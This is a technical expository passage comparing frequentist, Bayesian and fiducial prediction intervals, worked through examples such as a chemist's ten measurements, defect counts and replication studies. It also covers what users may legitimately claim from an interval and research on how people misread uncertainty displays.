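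Several researchers have combined the two methods in this way, with a Bayesian model supplying the scores. The laboratory whose model sets the standard deviation of its readings at 1 instead of 2 has a 95 percent interval that contains only about 67 percent of them. If it sets the width by ranking how far past readings fell from the model's forecast, the interval grows to about ±3.92 and its coverage returns to 95 percent. The model is still wrong and gives this wider interval a probability of about 0.9999, so the laboratory can report 95 percent as the interval's coverage but not as the model's credibility.

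## When the three readings give the same interval and when they part

All three readings can give the interval 40.5 to 59.5 for the chemist's eleventh measurement. They agree because the normal model keeps its form when the unit or zero point of the scale changes. The agreement ends when the model lacks this property or the user already knows something about μ or σ.

### One interval from three calculations

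Frequentists and followers of Fisher both solve the pivot T for the next measurement. A Bayesian gets the same interval from a prior density proportional to 1/σ, which is flat in μ and in the logarithm of σ:

1. Given the data, 9s²/σ² follows the chi-squared distribution with 9 degrees of freedom.
2. For any given σ, μ is normal with mean 50 and variance σ²/10.
3. The next measurement adds its own variance σ². Averaging over σ gives 50 plus 4.195 times a variable with Student's t distribution with 9 degrees of freedom, and so the interval 40.5 to 59.5.

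The distributions in steps 1 and 2 are the ones Fisher derived as fiducial distributions in 1935.

To see why 1/σ works, write the sample as x̄ = μ + σe and s = σr, where e and r are the relative errors of the two estimates. Their joint density g(e, r) does not depend on μ or σ. A frequentist keeps μ and σ fixed and lets e and r vary from sample to sample. Fisher kept the data fixed and let e and r retain the density g. For a Bayesian, the density of the observed x̄ and s is g(e, r)/σ². Changing variables from μ and σ to e and r, with the data fixed, multiplies this by σ³/s. For a prior π, the posterior density of the errors is therefore proportional to

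$$g(e,r)\times\sigma\,\pi(\mu,\sigma).$$

If π is 1/σ, the last two factors cancel, and the Bayesian ends up with g as well.

Another prior, 1/σ², looks just as uninformative, and a change of units alters either prior only by a constant factor. But 1/σ² gives extra weight to errors that make s too large. It leads to a t distribution with 10 degrees of freedom and the interval 41.1 to 58.9, which has 93.6 percent coverage for every μ and σ. If a forecaster bought or sold contracts on this interval at a price of 0.95, a gambler who always bet against the interval would gain 0.014 per contract on average, whatever the population.

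Eaton and Sudderth (1999), in *Consistency and strong inconsistency of group-invariant predictive inferences*, proved a general version of this. They call a forecast invariant if it changes along with the units. If the chemist's results were temperatures in Celsius, for example, converting them to Fahrenheit would turn 40.5 to 59.5 into 104.9 to 139.1. Under their assumptions, solving the pivot gives the same invariant forecast as using the right Haar prior, which here is 1/σ. Against any essentially different invariant forecast, a bettor can use a scheme with a guaranteed minimum average gain. The plug-in forecast is one example, and a forecaster who uses it loses an average of 0.045 per contract on its 95 percent interval.

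The betting result does not conflict with Brown's discovery that t intervals have recognisable subsets. A gambler who bets only on samples in Brown's class also gains on average for every μ and σ, but the gain shrinks toward zero as μ moves away from the number chosen in advance, so no positive minimum gain is guaranteed.

But solving a pivot does not always protect a forecaster from this kind of betting scheme. Eaton and Sudderth consider forecasts of several correlated quantities under two sets of unit changes, one allowing all linear recombinations of the quantities and the other only some. Each set has its own pivot forecast, and the two forecasts differ. The forecast that respects all recombinations also respects the smaller set, so the theorem for the smaller set shows that it is open to such a scheme.

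Statisticians have also looked for reasons to prefer the shared forecast. Hora and Buehler connected Fisher's method with invariant forecasting in *Fiducial Theory and Invariant Prediction* (1967). In *Fiducial theory and optimal inference*, Taraldsen and Lindqvist showed that in models with this kind of symmetry, the fiducial distribution determines the best frequentist procedures among those that respect changes of units. Bolik and Hofmann, in *Optimality of the Right-Invariant Prior* (2024), consider forecasts of the next observation that need not respect the symmetry. According to an earlier result, the right-invariant prior minimises the worst-case Kullback–Leibler risk, which measures how far a forecast distribution lies from the true one. They found that the old proof's assumptions were too strong to hold in most practical cases and gave a new proof under more suitable ones.

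By Lindley's condition, a fiducial distribution for a single real parameter is a Bayesian posterior if and only if the problem has the symmetry called invariance (Panaretos, 2012, *Commentary by Victor M. Panaretos*). The statistician David Brillinger wanted to know whether the fiducial distribution of the correlation coefficient, Fisher's first example, is the posterior for some prior, so he looked for conditions under which a problem is invariant.

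### Other location-scale families and ancillary statistics

A location-scale family consists of all the distributions that result from shifting and stretching one fixed shape. The shape can be a bell curve, but also a logistic or an extreme-value curve, and the logarithms of Weibull lifetimes belong to such a family too. Tian and colleagues proved three results for forecasting an independent observation from the same distribution:

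1. With the prior 1/σ, the posterior distribution of the estimation errors equals their frequentist distribution among samples with the same ancillary statistic.
2. The Bayesian upper prediction bound has exact coverage at every level.
3. A standard form of the generalized fiducial distribution equals the posterior, so its prediction bounds are the same.

The ancillary statistic here is the relative spacing of the measurements, which is the pattern left after subtracting the estimated location and dividing by the estimated scale. For normal data it is independent of the errors in x̄ and s, so the chemist can ignore it. For other distributions it gives information about how large those errors are likely to be, and the Bayesian calculation automatically accounts for this.

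A frequentist can also ignore the spacing. Tian and colleagues show that the calibrated bootstrap, which adjusts the plug-in method by simulation, has exact coverage in these families but generally gives a slightly different interval from the Bayesian one. The same data then generally give two exact 95 percent intervals, and only the one that conditions on the spacing matches the Bayesian interval.

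For two observations from a uniform distribution of width 1, Bayesian and frequentist intervals can differ greatly, depending on which repetitions the frequentist counts. A Bayesian with a flat prior for the centre gets an interval whose width depends on the distance between the observations. A frequentist who counts only pairs with the observed distance gets the same interval. A frequentist who counts all pairs may instead use an interval of fixed width, which also has 95 percent coverage.

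Whether the theorem applies also depends on how the experiment ends. It covers complete samples and lifetime tests that stop after a planned number of failures, but not tests that stop at a fixed time. Suppose an engineer tests ten pumps with exponential lifetimes and sees five failures in a total running time of 100 hours. With a prior proportional to 1/θ for the failure rate θ, the upper 95 percent limit for the life of a new pump is 100 × (20^(1/5) − 1), or 82 hours. The limit is the same whether the engineer planned to stop at the fifth failure or at a fixed time, because Bayes's theorem uses only the data that occurred. However, the method's coverage is exactly 95 percent only under the first plan. Under the second, this prior gives no forecast if no pump fails before the test ends.

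### Counts

An inspector finds 2 defective parts in a sample of 20 and wants an upper 95 percent limit for the number of defective parts in the next 20. Tian and colleagues describe several methods for this problem, which give different limits.

The conservative frequentist method uses the total number of defects among all 40 parts. Given that total, the distribution of the number in the first 20 does not depend on the defect rate. With 9 defects in total, the chance of finding 2 or fewer in the first 20 is 6.4 percent. With 10 it is 3.2 percent, so the inspector rejects a total of 10, and the limit for the next 20 parts is 9 − 2 = 7.

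| Method | Upper 95% limit |
|---|---|
| Conservative frequentist | 7 |
| Bayesian, Jeffreys prior | 6 |
| Bayesian, uniform prior | 7 |
| Fiducial | 6 |

The Jeffreys prior is a standard default that favours defect rates near 0 and 1. It gives a probability of 0.923 to 5 or fewer defects and 0.961 to 6 or fewer. The uniform prior gives 6 or fewer a probability of 0.946, just short of the target, so its limit is 7. The fiducial method uses an extra random number to choose one defect rate among those that fit the count, though there are other ways to choose.

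No method can have coverage of exactly 95 percent here for every defect rate. The user must choose between a guaranteed minimum coverage, which makes most intervals too wide, and coverage that is close to 95 percent but sometimes falls below it. In an earlier version of their article, Tian and colleagues compared four non-Bayesian methods for binomial counts. The conservative method had the highest coverage, a method based on an approximate pivot had the lowest, and the fiducial method and one by David Hinkley were in between. They recommend the conservative method to anyone who needs the guarantee.

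Two schools can arrive at the same limit without this symmetry. Hinkley's method needs no prior and uses only the distribution of defects given the total, but for binomial counts, simple algebra shows that its predictive distribution is identical to the one from a uniform prior. Neither school can claim exact coverage for the resulting limit.

### Models without an exact pivot

The gamma distribution has a shape parameter that no change of units can remove. Tian and colleagues simulated gamma samples of different sizes and compared four approaches:

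- the plug-in method;
- the calibrated bootstrap;
- the direct bootstrap, which averages forecasts over parameter estimates from simulated samples;
- fiducial prediction, in two versions.

The calibrated bootstrap did best, with coverage close to the nominal level even in small samples. Both fiducial versions also covered well, but less well than the calibrated bootstrap in small samples. This fits the earlier gamma simulations by Wang and colleagues. The direct bootstrap covered too little and was no better than the plug-in method, even though it appears to allow for errors in the estimates. Results for the inverse Gaussian distribution, another model for positive quantities, were similar.

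The two fiducial versions also show why "the fiducial interval" is no longer uniquely defined outside the symmetric families. One version uses the general recipe for turning simulated errors into parameter values. The other starts from the ratio of the arithmetic to the geometric mean, which does not depend on the unit of measurement, and approximates its distribution by a scaled chi-squared distribution. Both are reasonable, but they give different fiducial distributions for the same data.

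For most forecasts of a single observation, these disagreements become small in large samples, because all the methods converge on the interval that someone who knew the parameters would give. A user with only ten measurements from a gamma distribution cannot rely on this convergence.

### Informative priors and wrong models

An informative prior moves the Bayesian interval away from the other two, as it did for the laboratory with the maker's records. If the prior information is wrong, the resulting error in the interval depends on the prior's weight relative to the data.

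Deliu and Liseo compared Bayesian and conformal prediction intervals on simulated counts. In each of 1,000 runs they drew 20 observations, each the number of successes in 20 trials with a success probability of 0.7, and computed 90 percent intervals for the next count. With the Jeffreys prior, the ordinary Bayesian interval did about as well as the conformal ones. Full conformal prediction gave the best balance of coverage and width, while split conformal intervals were more variable and slightly wider. These results alone give a user no clear reason to prefer conformal prediction.

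Deliu and Liseo then made the prior stronger. The Bayesian intervals lost their coverage when the prior favoured the wrong values, while the conformal intervals' coverage stayed above 90 percent for every prior. The conformal intervals were narrowest when the prior mean was near 0.7 and widened when the prior conflicted with the data.

A rough calculation for the same design shows how large the loss can be. Suppose the prior carries as much weight as 400 trials with a 30 percent success rate, and the data consist of 280 successes in 400 trials. The posterior mean is 0.5, and the 90 percent interval for the next count runs from 6 to 14. If the true success probability is 0.7, the next count falls in that range only 58 percent of the time. A Bayesian would fairly reply that someone who really had 400 relevant earlier trials should hold this prior, but a user who chose the prior carelessly cannot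 defend it that way.

A wrong model can spoil all three readings without making them disagree. If the chemist's population is far from normal, the frequentist, the Bayesian with the prior 1/σ and the follower of Fisher still calculate 40.5 to 59.5, and the 95 percent they attach to it is wrong. Their agreement is not evidence that the interval is right, because all three assume a normal population.

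### Intervals built to satisfy two readings

Some statisticians choose a prior, called a matching prior, so that Bayesian intervals also have the stated coverage. For location-scale families, the prior 1/σ matches exactly for predictions and, as Tian and colleagues note, for μ, σ and certain functions of them, such as quantiles. For binomial counts, the Jeffreys prior matches approximately, even in samples of moderate size.

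A prior chosen for matching no longer describes what anyone believes. The engineer with the pumps would need one prior for a test that stops at the fifth failure and possibly another for a test that stops at a fixed time, although the stopping plan gives no information about the pumps. A chemist who knows that σ is usually near 6 has to leave this knowledge out of the prior. A prior that matches for one quantity may also fail to match for another. For example, the flat prior gives exact intervals for a normal mean μ but bad ones for μ².

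Hoff's (2021) method in *Bayes-optimal prediction with frequentist coverage control* fixes the coverage at 95 percent for every parameter value and uses the prior only to decide for which of those values the interval should be short. In the laboratory example, the prior can come from the maker's records, which describe the instrument's bias θ as normal with mean 0 and variance 1.

1. Let x be the reading already taken, y the next one, and z their average. Given z, the next reading is normal with mean z and variance 1/2, whatever the bias.
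2. For each z, choose a set of values of y that has probability 0.95 under this distribution. Any such choice gives a method with 95 percent coverage for every bias.
3. Choose the sets that make the interval shortest on average under the prior. With these records, each set is centred on 2z/3 instead of z.
4. After reading x, report every y that belongs to the set for its own z.

The table compares the result with the pivot's interval, x ± 2.77, and the Bayesian one, x/2 ± 2.40.

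| Method | Interval if x = 0 | Interval if x = 3 | Average width if the records are right | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pivot | −2.77 to 2.77 | 0.23 to 5.77 | 5.5 | 95% for every bias |
| Hoff | −2.36 to 2.36 | −0.82 to 5.33 | 5.1 | 95% for every bias |
| Bayesian | −2.40 to 2.40 | −0.90 to 3.90 | 4.8 | 95% on average over the records |

Hoff's interval is about 8 percent shorter than the pivot's on average and has the same guarantee. But it can be wider when the records are misleading. After a reading of 4, it runs from −0.60 to 6.33, which is 25 percent wider than the pivot's. The laboratory also can't read the 95 percent as a Bayesian probability, because someone who believes the records would give the interval a probability of 94.6 percent after a reading of 0 and 97.0 percent after a reading of 3.

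The method needs a complete sufficient statistic for the old and new data together. Complete means that a function of the statistic can average to zero under every parameter value only if the function is itself zero. Many standard models have such a statistic, but for discrete data, intervals with constant coverage may not exist, and the best procedure of this type may not be the best possible. Hoff shows that when the model allows every continuous distribution, the optimal method is full conformal prediction with the Bayesian predictive density as the score. Deliu and Liseo point out that calculating this directly requires refitting the Bayesian model for every candidate value, although reweighting one set of posterior draws, or using an exact formula in simple models, avoids most of the computation.

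Martin and Lingham (2018), in *Prior-free probabilistic prediction of future observations*, try to keep coverage and still say something about individual values without a prior. They start from a predictive distribution much like the fiducial one, with cumulative probability G(y), and give each possible value y the plausibility

$$1-|2G(y)-1|.$$

For the chemist, 50 has plausibility 1, 55.8 has 0.20 and 59.5 has 0.05. The interval 40.5 to 59.5 consists of the values with plausibility at least 0.05. Martin and Lingham prove that such a region has at least the stated coverage for any sample size if G, evaluated at the value that occurs, is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 for every parameter value.

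They consider it an advantage that each value in the region is individually plausible, and write that no frequentist, Bayesian or fiducial interval gives its members such a meaning. But conformal prediction comes close, since it also tests each candidate value separately. Plausibilities are not probabilities. The values 49, 50 and 51 each have a plausibility above 0.8, so a user cannot add plausibilities up or use them as weights in an expected loss. The condition on G also holds exactly where the data and the future value can be combined into a pivot, as in many problems with the symmetry described above. The chemist already had an exact interval in those problems. The guarantee is least certain in problems without one, where users need it most.

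### Exchanging one claim for another

The three claims are not interchangeable even when the numbers are identical. Suppose the chemist computes the t interval, which needs no prior, and then states that the next measurement lies between 40.5 and 59.5 with probability 0.95. Neyman (1956) saw this kind of step as the basic error of the fiducial argument: probability statements about random variables "usually cease to be valid" when someone replaces the variables with their observed values. The matching Bayesian interval does not justify the step, because it shows only that a person with a certain prior could make the statement.

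A chemist may have prior knowledge about σ equivalent to 20 degrees of freedom with σ near 6. The normal model still holds, so the chemist can still claim that the method that produced the interval 40.5 to 59.5 has 95 percent coverage. But with this prior knowledge, Bayes's theorem gives that interval a probability of only 0.89. The chemist can't make the fiducial claim either, because Fisher required that the user have no prior knowledge of the parameters.

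Selection has the opposite effect. Suppose a laboratory takes one sample of ten from each solution and issues a forecast only when s is 4 or less. Among solutions with σ = 6, these forecasts succeed at most 87 percent of the time, so the coverage claim doesn't hold for the forecasts the laboratory issues. The pivot no longer has a t distribution among the selected samples, so the fiducial claim has no basis either. A Bayesian with the prior 1/σ still gives each issued interval a probability of 0.95, because the decision to issue it depended only on data the calculation already uses.

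A Bayesian who uses the prior 1/σ with normal data, and forecasts after every sample, can also claim 95 percent coverage without further assumptions, because coverage follows from the model alone. A frequentist who wants to make the Bayesian claim has to adopt a prior, and 1/σ is a strange one to believe. That prior makes a σ between 1 and 10 exactly as credible as one between 1,000 and 10,000, which no chemist familiar with the instrument would accept.

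A chemist does not have to believe the prior literally, as long as the chemist's actual knowledge would not change the interval much. Ten measurements outweigh vague opinions about σ, and even changing the prior from 1/σ to 1/σ² moved each end by only 0.6. A chemist whose knowledge is that weak can reasonably give this particular range a probability of about 95 percent. That probability rests on a judgement about the chemist's own information, which the t table does not provide.

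## What a user may claim in common situations

The chemist's interval of 40.5 to 59.5 supports different claims depending on how it is used. The chemist may want to forecast one measurement or make a long series of forecasts, each from a new sample. A laboratory may adopt 40.5 to 59.5 as fixed limits and check a thousand later results against them.

### Single forecasts, series and reused limits

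For each use, the table gives a sentence that each reading supports and a similar one that it does not. All the sentences assume the normal model.

| Use | Reading | May say | May not say |
|---|---|---|---|
| One forecast | Frequentist | "My method's ranges contain the next measurement in 95% of repetitions. This time it gave 40.5 to 59.5." | "The next measurement has a 95% chance of lying between 40.5 and 59.5." |
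| | Bayesian | "Given these data and my prior, the next measurement lies between 40.5 and 59.5 with probability 0.95." | "Anyone with these data should give this range a probability of 0.95." |
| | Fiducial | "I know nothing about μ and σ beyond these data, and the next measurement lies between 40.5 and 59.5 with probability 0.95." | "More measurements of this solution will confirm the 0.95." |
| Series, each from a new sample | Frequentist | "About 95% of these forecasts will succeed." | "About 95% of the forecasts with a small s will succeed." |
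| | Bayesian | "I expect 95% of these forecasts to succeed." | "I used an informative prior, and 95% will succeed whatever the true parameters are." |
| | Fiducial | "About 95% of these forecasts will succeed." | "About 95% will succeed among samples with a mean of 50 and an s of 4." |
| One range, 1,000 later results | Frequentist | "With 95% confidence, this range contains at least 83% of the population." | "About 950 of the 1,000 results will fall in this range." |
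| | Bayesian | "I expect 950 hits, and I give a probability of 0.95 to at least about 830." | "I give a probability of 0.95 to at least 938 hits." |
| | Fiducial | "This range contains at least 83% of the population with probability 0.95." | "The share of hits will approach 95%." |

A Bayesian who uses the prior 1/σ may also make the frequentist's claim about the success rate over a series of intervals. The laboratory that based its prior on the maker's records may not, because the success rate of its intervals depends on the instrument's bias.

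The figure of 938 hits comes from wrongly treating the thousand results as independent trials, each with a 0.95 chance of success. The results are dependent because the chemist judges them all by the same interval. If the ten original measurements happened to lie too close together, the interval is too narrow for every later result.

Let C be the interval's content, the probability that any one later result falls inside it. Over all samples of ten, C averages 0.95 and has a variance of about 0.0036. The share of hits among m later results therefore has variance

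$$\operatorname{Var}(C)+\frac{0.95\times0.05-\operatorname{Var}(C)}{m}\;\approx\;0.0036+\frac{0.0439}{m}.$$

More results reduce the second term but not the first. If the chemist takes a new sample for each forecast, the variance is 0.0475/m, which goes to zero as m grows. The table shows the standard deviation of the share of hits in both cases.

| Later results | One interval for all | New sample for each |
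|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.0 points | 6.9 points |
| 100 | 6.4 points | 2.2 points |
| 1,000 | 6.1 points | 0.7 points |
| Without limit | 6.0 points | 0 |

After a hundred results, checking more hardly brings the share inside the interval closer to 95 percent. Because all the results share the same error in the limits, misses also tend to cluster. If the first new result falls outside the interval, the chance that the second does too rises from 5 to about 12 percent. A laboratory that sees two misses in a row should therefore suspect its limits as well as its instrument. It can avoid much of the problem by recomputing the limits as results accumulate, or by using a tolerance interval from the start.

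### Sealed results and extra knowledge

When the result is already sealed in an envelope, Bayesian and fiducial users may make the same claims as before, but a frequentist may claim less. Extra knowledge affects what all three may claim. In the table, the chemist also knows that σ is usually near 6, and this knowledge has a weight equivalent to 20 degrees of freedom.

| Situation | Reading | May say | May not say |
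|---|---|---|---|
| Sealed result | Frequentist | "My method's ranges contain such results in 95% of repetitions." | "The number in this envelope lies between 40.5 and 59.5 with probability 0.95." |
| | Bayesian | "On my information, the number lies between 40.5 and 59.5 with probability 0.95." | "My colleague, who has read it, should also say 0.95." |
| | Fiducial | "I know nothing beyond the ten results, and the number lies between 40.5 and 59.5 with probability 0.95." | "It still does, now that my colleague has called the number surprising." |
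| σ known to be near 6 | Frequentist | "The method has 95% coverage for every σ." | "So 95% is the best forecast for this sample." |
| | Bayesian | "The range 40.5 to 59.5 has probability 0.89. My 95% range is 38.3 to 61.7." | "The range 40.5 to 59.5 has probability 0.95." |
| | Fiducial | "The pivot has a t distribution over all samples." | "The range 40.5 to 59.5 has probability 0.95." |

Lee views the 95 percent as a forecast of success. On that view, a frequentist could say more about the envelope: "Knowing only which method I used, I forecast with probability 0.95 that the range contains the sealed number." The words "knowing only which method I used" are essential, because a chemist who also knows that σ is usually near 6 should not offer 0.95 as a forecast based on everything they know.

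Users can also make too much of what is special about a case. *Outcome orientation*, an article on medical reasoning, describes people who predict outcomes one at a time, with a causal story for each, and ignore how often similar events happen. A doctor who sets aside a 95 percent interval because a patient "seems strong" makes this mistake, unless the doctor has some idea of how often strong patients fall outside it. The chemist's knowledge about σ is different because it comes with a weight and is used to calculate a new interval.

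### Where the mean of a repeat study will fall

Researchers often want to know what would happen if someone repeated their study. Many use the 95 percent confidence interval for the mean to answer this, but it contains the mean of an equal-sized repeat only about 83 percent of the time. With a known σ, the derivation is short:

1. The first study has mean x̄₁ and confidence interval x̄₁ ± 1.96σ/√n.
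2. The repeat has mean x̄₂. Both means have variance σ²/n and they are independent, so their difference has variance 2σ²/n.
3. The interval contains x̄₂ when the two means differ by less than 1.96σ/√n. In units of the standard deviation of the difference, this is 1.96/√2 = 1.386.
4. A standard normal variable lies within 1.386 of zero with probability 0.834.

A 95 percent confidence interval for a mean, calculated from one sample, allows for the error in that sample's mean but not for the error in the mean of a second sample. To contain the second mean 95 percent of the time, the interval has to be √2 times as wide if the samples are the same size.

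Cumming (2006), in *Understanding Replication*, points out that 83.4 percent is an average over very different intervals. Half of all 95 percent confidence intervals would contain more than 89.6 percent of repeat means, while the few that miss μ would contain less than half of them. If σ is unknown and both studies have 20 observations, the average is 84.5 percent. For the chemist's ten measurements, it is 85.6 percent.

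| Reading | May say about the mean of ten more measurements | May not say |
|---|---|---|
| Frequentist | "My method's ranges contain the repeat's mean in 95% of pairs of studies. This time it gave 46.0 to 54.0." | "Confidence intervals like 47.1 to 52.9 contain the repeat's mean 95% of the time." |
| Bayesian, prior 1/σ | "The repeat's mean lies between 46.0 and 54.0 with probability 0.95." | "It lies between 47.1 and 52.9 with probability 0.95, because μ does." |
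| Fiducial | "I know nothing beyond these data, and the repeat's mean lies between 46.0 and 54.0 with probability 0.95." | "It lies there with probability 0.95, although earlier studies gave means near 60." |

The sample size of the repeat study matters too. *A scoping review on metrics to quantify reproducibility* lists two measures of agreement. Capture probability is how often the repeat's result falls in the original confidence interval. Coverage, as that literature uses the term, is how often the original result falls in the repeat's interval. With equal sample sizes and a known σ, both are 83.4 percent. If the repeat is ten times as large, the original interval contains the repeat's mean 94 percent of the time, but the repeat's narrower interval contains the original mean only 45 percent of the time. A replication project could therefore report 94 or 45 percent agreement, depending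 on which measure it uses, even when the results differ only because of sampling error.

In 2005 the psychologist Peter Killeen proposed reporting the probability that a repeat of an experiment would give a result in the same direction. The editor of *Psychological Science* then asked authors to report it. Cumming notes that Killeen had rediscovered an analysis by Fisher. Suppose the observed effect is 1.96 standard errors above zero, which is barely statistically significant. The difference between the repeat's result and the original has a standard deviation of √2 standard errors, so the repeat's result is above zero with fiducial probability Φ(1.96/√2) = 0.917.

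The actual chance that a repeat agrees in direction with the original depends on the true effect. It is 0.975 if the true effect equals the observed one and 0.5 if there is no effect. In a field where no effect was real, Killeen's probabilities would average about 0.70, but only half of the repeats would agree. Fisher required that the user have no prior knowledge, so a researcher who knows that most effects in a field are close to zero should not use Killeen's probability.

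*Introducing prediction intervals for sample means*, by Contini, Spence and Stanley, shows laboratory staff how to calculate an interval for the mean of a later sample. In its invented example, 100 adults have an average blood concentration of 80 parts per million with a variance of 225, and the laboratory will later test 200 adults. The two means have estimated variances of 2.25 and 1.125, so their difference has a standard deviation of 1.837. With a t multiplier of 1.984, the 95 percent prediction interval for the second mean is 76.35 to 83.65. The 95 percent confidence interval is 77.0 to 83.0, but intervals calculated that way would contain the second mean only about 89 percent of the time.

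Contini and colleagues interpret their result as a 95 percent chance that a second mean will fall between 76.35 and 83.65, as long as the two means differ only through sampling error. They are right to include this condition, because a new population or a change in the instrument could also move the mean. But they do not specify what kind of chance this is. A frequentist may not make this claim about these specific limits, and a Bayesian would have to add a prior to make it.

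### Experiments on how people read intervals

Cumming reports an internet study in which researchers published in leading psychology, neuroscience and medical journals saw a mean with its 95 percent confidence interval. They marked where ten repeat means might plausibly fall. Most seemed to believe that the interval would contain about 95 percent of repeat means, leaving about 5 percent outside, but the correct figure for those outside is 16.6 percent.

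Readers also mistake certainty about an average for certainty about individual outcomes. Hofman, Goldstein and Hullman (2020) tested this in *How Visualizing Inferential Uncertainty Can Mislead Readers About Treatment Effects*. They used a game in which two equally skilled players slide boulders across ice and the longer slide wins a prize of 250 in game money. Participants could rent a special boulder that slid 104 metres on average instead of 100. Single slides had a standard deviation of 15.3 metres, so the special boulder would win only 57 percent of the time.

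Every participant saw a chart of the same 1,000 slides per boulder. Some charts showed 95 percent confidence intervals for the average, which extended about 1 metre each way and did not overlap. Others showed 95 percent prediction intervals for a single slide, which extended 30 metres each way and overlapped almost completely. After excluding people who failed an attention check, Hofman and colleagues analysed 1,743 responses.

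| | Confidence intervals | Prediction intervals | Correct value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated chance of winning | 86% | 67% | 57% |
| Price offered for the boulder | 80 | 50 | 17.5 |

The correct price assumes a player who cares only about average winnings. When the captions described both kinds of interval, the offers were 72 and 54, so explaining the difference in words only partly corrected the impression from the chart.

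A second experiment with 1,830 usable responses added a larger effect and other kinds of chart. For the original small effect, people offered 88 after seeing confidence intervals, 70 when the same intervals appeared on an axis wide enough for individual slides, 52 with prediction intervals and 49 with an animation of individual slides. Hofman and colleagues also asked participants to draw the distribution of slides they expected, and those who had seen confidence intervals drew it too narrow. Prediction intervals helped in both experiments, but people still offered far too much for the small effect.

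Experts make the same mistake. *An illusion of predictability in scientific results*, by Zhang, Heck and colleagues, reports three preregistered, randomised experiments with medical professionals, data scientists and tenure-track faculty. Participants who saw only the uncertainty about the averages could greatly overestimate treatment effects. Also showing the spread of individual outcomes made their judgements more accurate.

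In the blog post *confusions about inference prediction and probability of superiority* (2023), Dean Eckles accepts that experts confuse the two kinds of uncertainty but criticises one measure used in this research, the chance that a treated person does better than an untreated one. That measure is right for the boulder game, where two players compete, but it is not the chance that treatment helps a given person. Eckles gives an example from the statistician David Hand, in which three equally common types of patient score 5, 1 and 3 without treatment and 0, 2 and 4 with it. Treatment helps two of the three types, but a random treated patient outscores a random untreated one only a third of the time. Anyone making a prediction about treatment therefore has to make clear whether it compares two people or two possible outcomes for the same person.

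The largest collection of evidence concerns confidence intervals. Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues (2026), in *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, reviewed 55 studies with over 15,000 participants. About 12 of them, with more than 5,700 participants, dealt with confidence intervals. In the best-known of these, 562 Dutch students and researchers judged six statements about a confidence interval from 0.1 to 0.4. The study's designers considered all six false, but only about 2 percent of participants agreed, and experience made almost no difference.

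That 2 percent probably overstates the confusion. One of the six statements was that "we can be 95% confident" that the true mean is in this range. Many textbooks use this phrase as shorthand for coverage, so some participants may have understood the method and accepted the familiar wording. The statement that the true mean lies in this range with 95 percent probability is a clearer test, because the confidence interval alone doesn't justify it. A Bayesian could assert it with a suitable prior.

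People can also misread a chart that shows the right interval. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), nurses and shift planners looked at forecasts with prediction intervals drawn as a band. When asked to pick the most and least uncertain days, many chose the days when the band was highest or lowest, not widest or narrowest. Brief explanations on the screen did not correct this. Even participants who understood the band were unsure what it meant for planning shifts, so an interval with excellent coverage may still not help a planner decide how many extra nurses to call in.

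### Wording a report

A report may show error bars without saying what they measure. A review of *Nature Methods* articles, cited by Hofman and colleagues, found that 49 percent of error bars showed standard errors, 42 percent showed standard deviations and 5 percent had no explanation. With 100 observations, a standard deviation bar is ten times as long as a standard error bar. *Enhancing Uncertainty Communication in Time Series Predictions* (2024) found forecast ranges labeled as credible intervals, prediction intervals, simulation percentiles and uncertainty intervals, and called for standard terms. Standard terms would help, but using one name for all these ranges would hide whether a range came from a prior or from a coverage calculation.

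Meta-analysis combines the results of several studies and distinguishes the average effect from the effect in a new setting. *Meta-Analysis with Untrusted Data* (2024) explains that a confidence interval only has to contain the average, while a prediction interval must contain most of the variation around it. Many researchers in the field therefore want systematic reviews to report prediction intervals. Suppose the estimated average effect is 0.30 with a standard error of 0.05, and true effects vary between studies with a known standard deviation of 0.20.

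| Target | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| Average true effect | 0.20 to 0.40 |
| True effect in a new study | −0.10 to 0.70 |
| Observed result of a new study with standard error 0.15 | −0.20 to 0.80 |

The usual prediction interval in meta-analysis is for the true effect in a new study, which nobody observes directly. A researcher who wants to check the forecast against the new study's published result needs a wider interval that also accounts for that study's sampling error.

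Social scientists who use conformal prediction emphasise that it needs few assumptions. *Conformal Inference for Experimental Attrition in Social Science Research* (2026) describes intervals for a new case from the same population, with guaranteed coverage in finite samples if the cases are exchangeable. This is a sound frequentist claim. The paper also says that narrower intervals imply more confidence in the prediction, which readers could easily misunderstand. A person whose 95 percent interval is narrower than another's has a more precise forecast, but the method does not guarantee that the narrower interval is more likely to contain the outcome.

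To know which claim a report is making, its reader needs to find five things in it:

- the target, such as one measurement, the mean of ten or a share of the population;
- whether each forecast uses new data or the same limits serve many cases;
- the model, including the conditions under which a new case still belongs to it;
- the meaning of the percentage, with the prior if the percentage is a Bayesian probability;
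- any relevant knowledge that the calculation left out, and any rule for deciding which intervals to publish.

A frequentist chemist could write: "We took ten measurements and assume that they and the next one come independently from the same normal population. The 95 percent prediction interval for one further measurement is 40.5 to 59.5. Over repeated samples, 95 percent of intervals computed this way contain the next measurement. We left out no relevant knowledge about the mean μ or standard deviation σ, and would have published the interval whatever the data. The interval is not meant for checking a long run of later measurements."

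A Bayesian would replace the sentence about repeated samples with "With a prior density proportional to 1/σ, the next measurement lies in this range with probability 0.95." A fiducial user would write, "We had no prior knowledge of μ or σ, and solving the t pivot for the next measurement gave this range a probability of 0.95."
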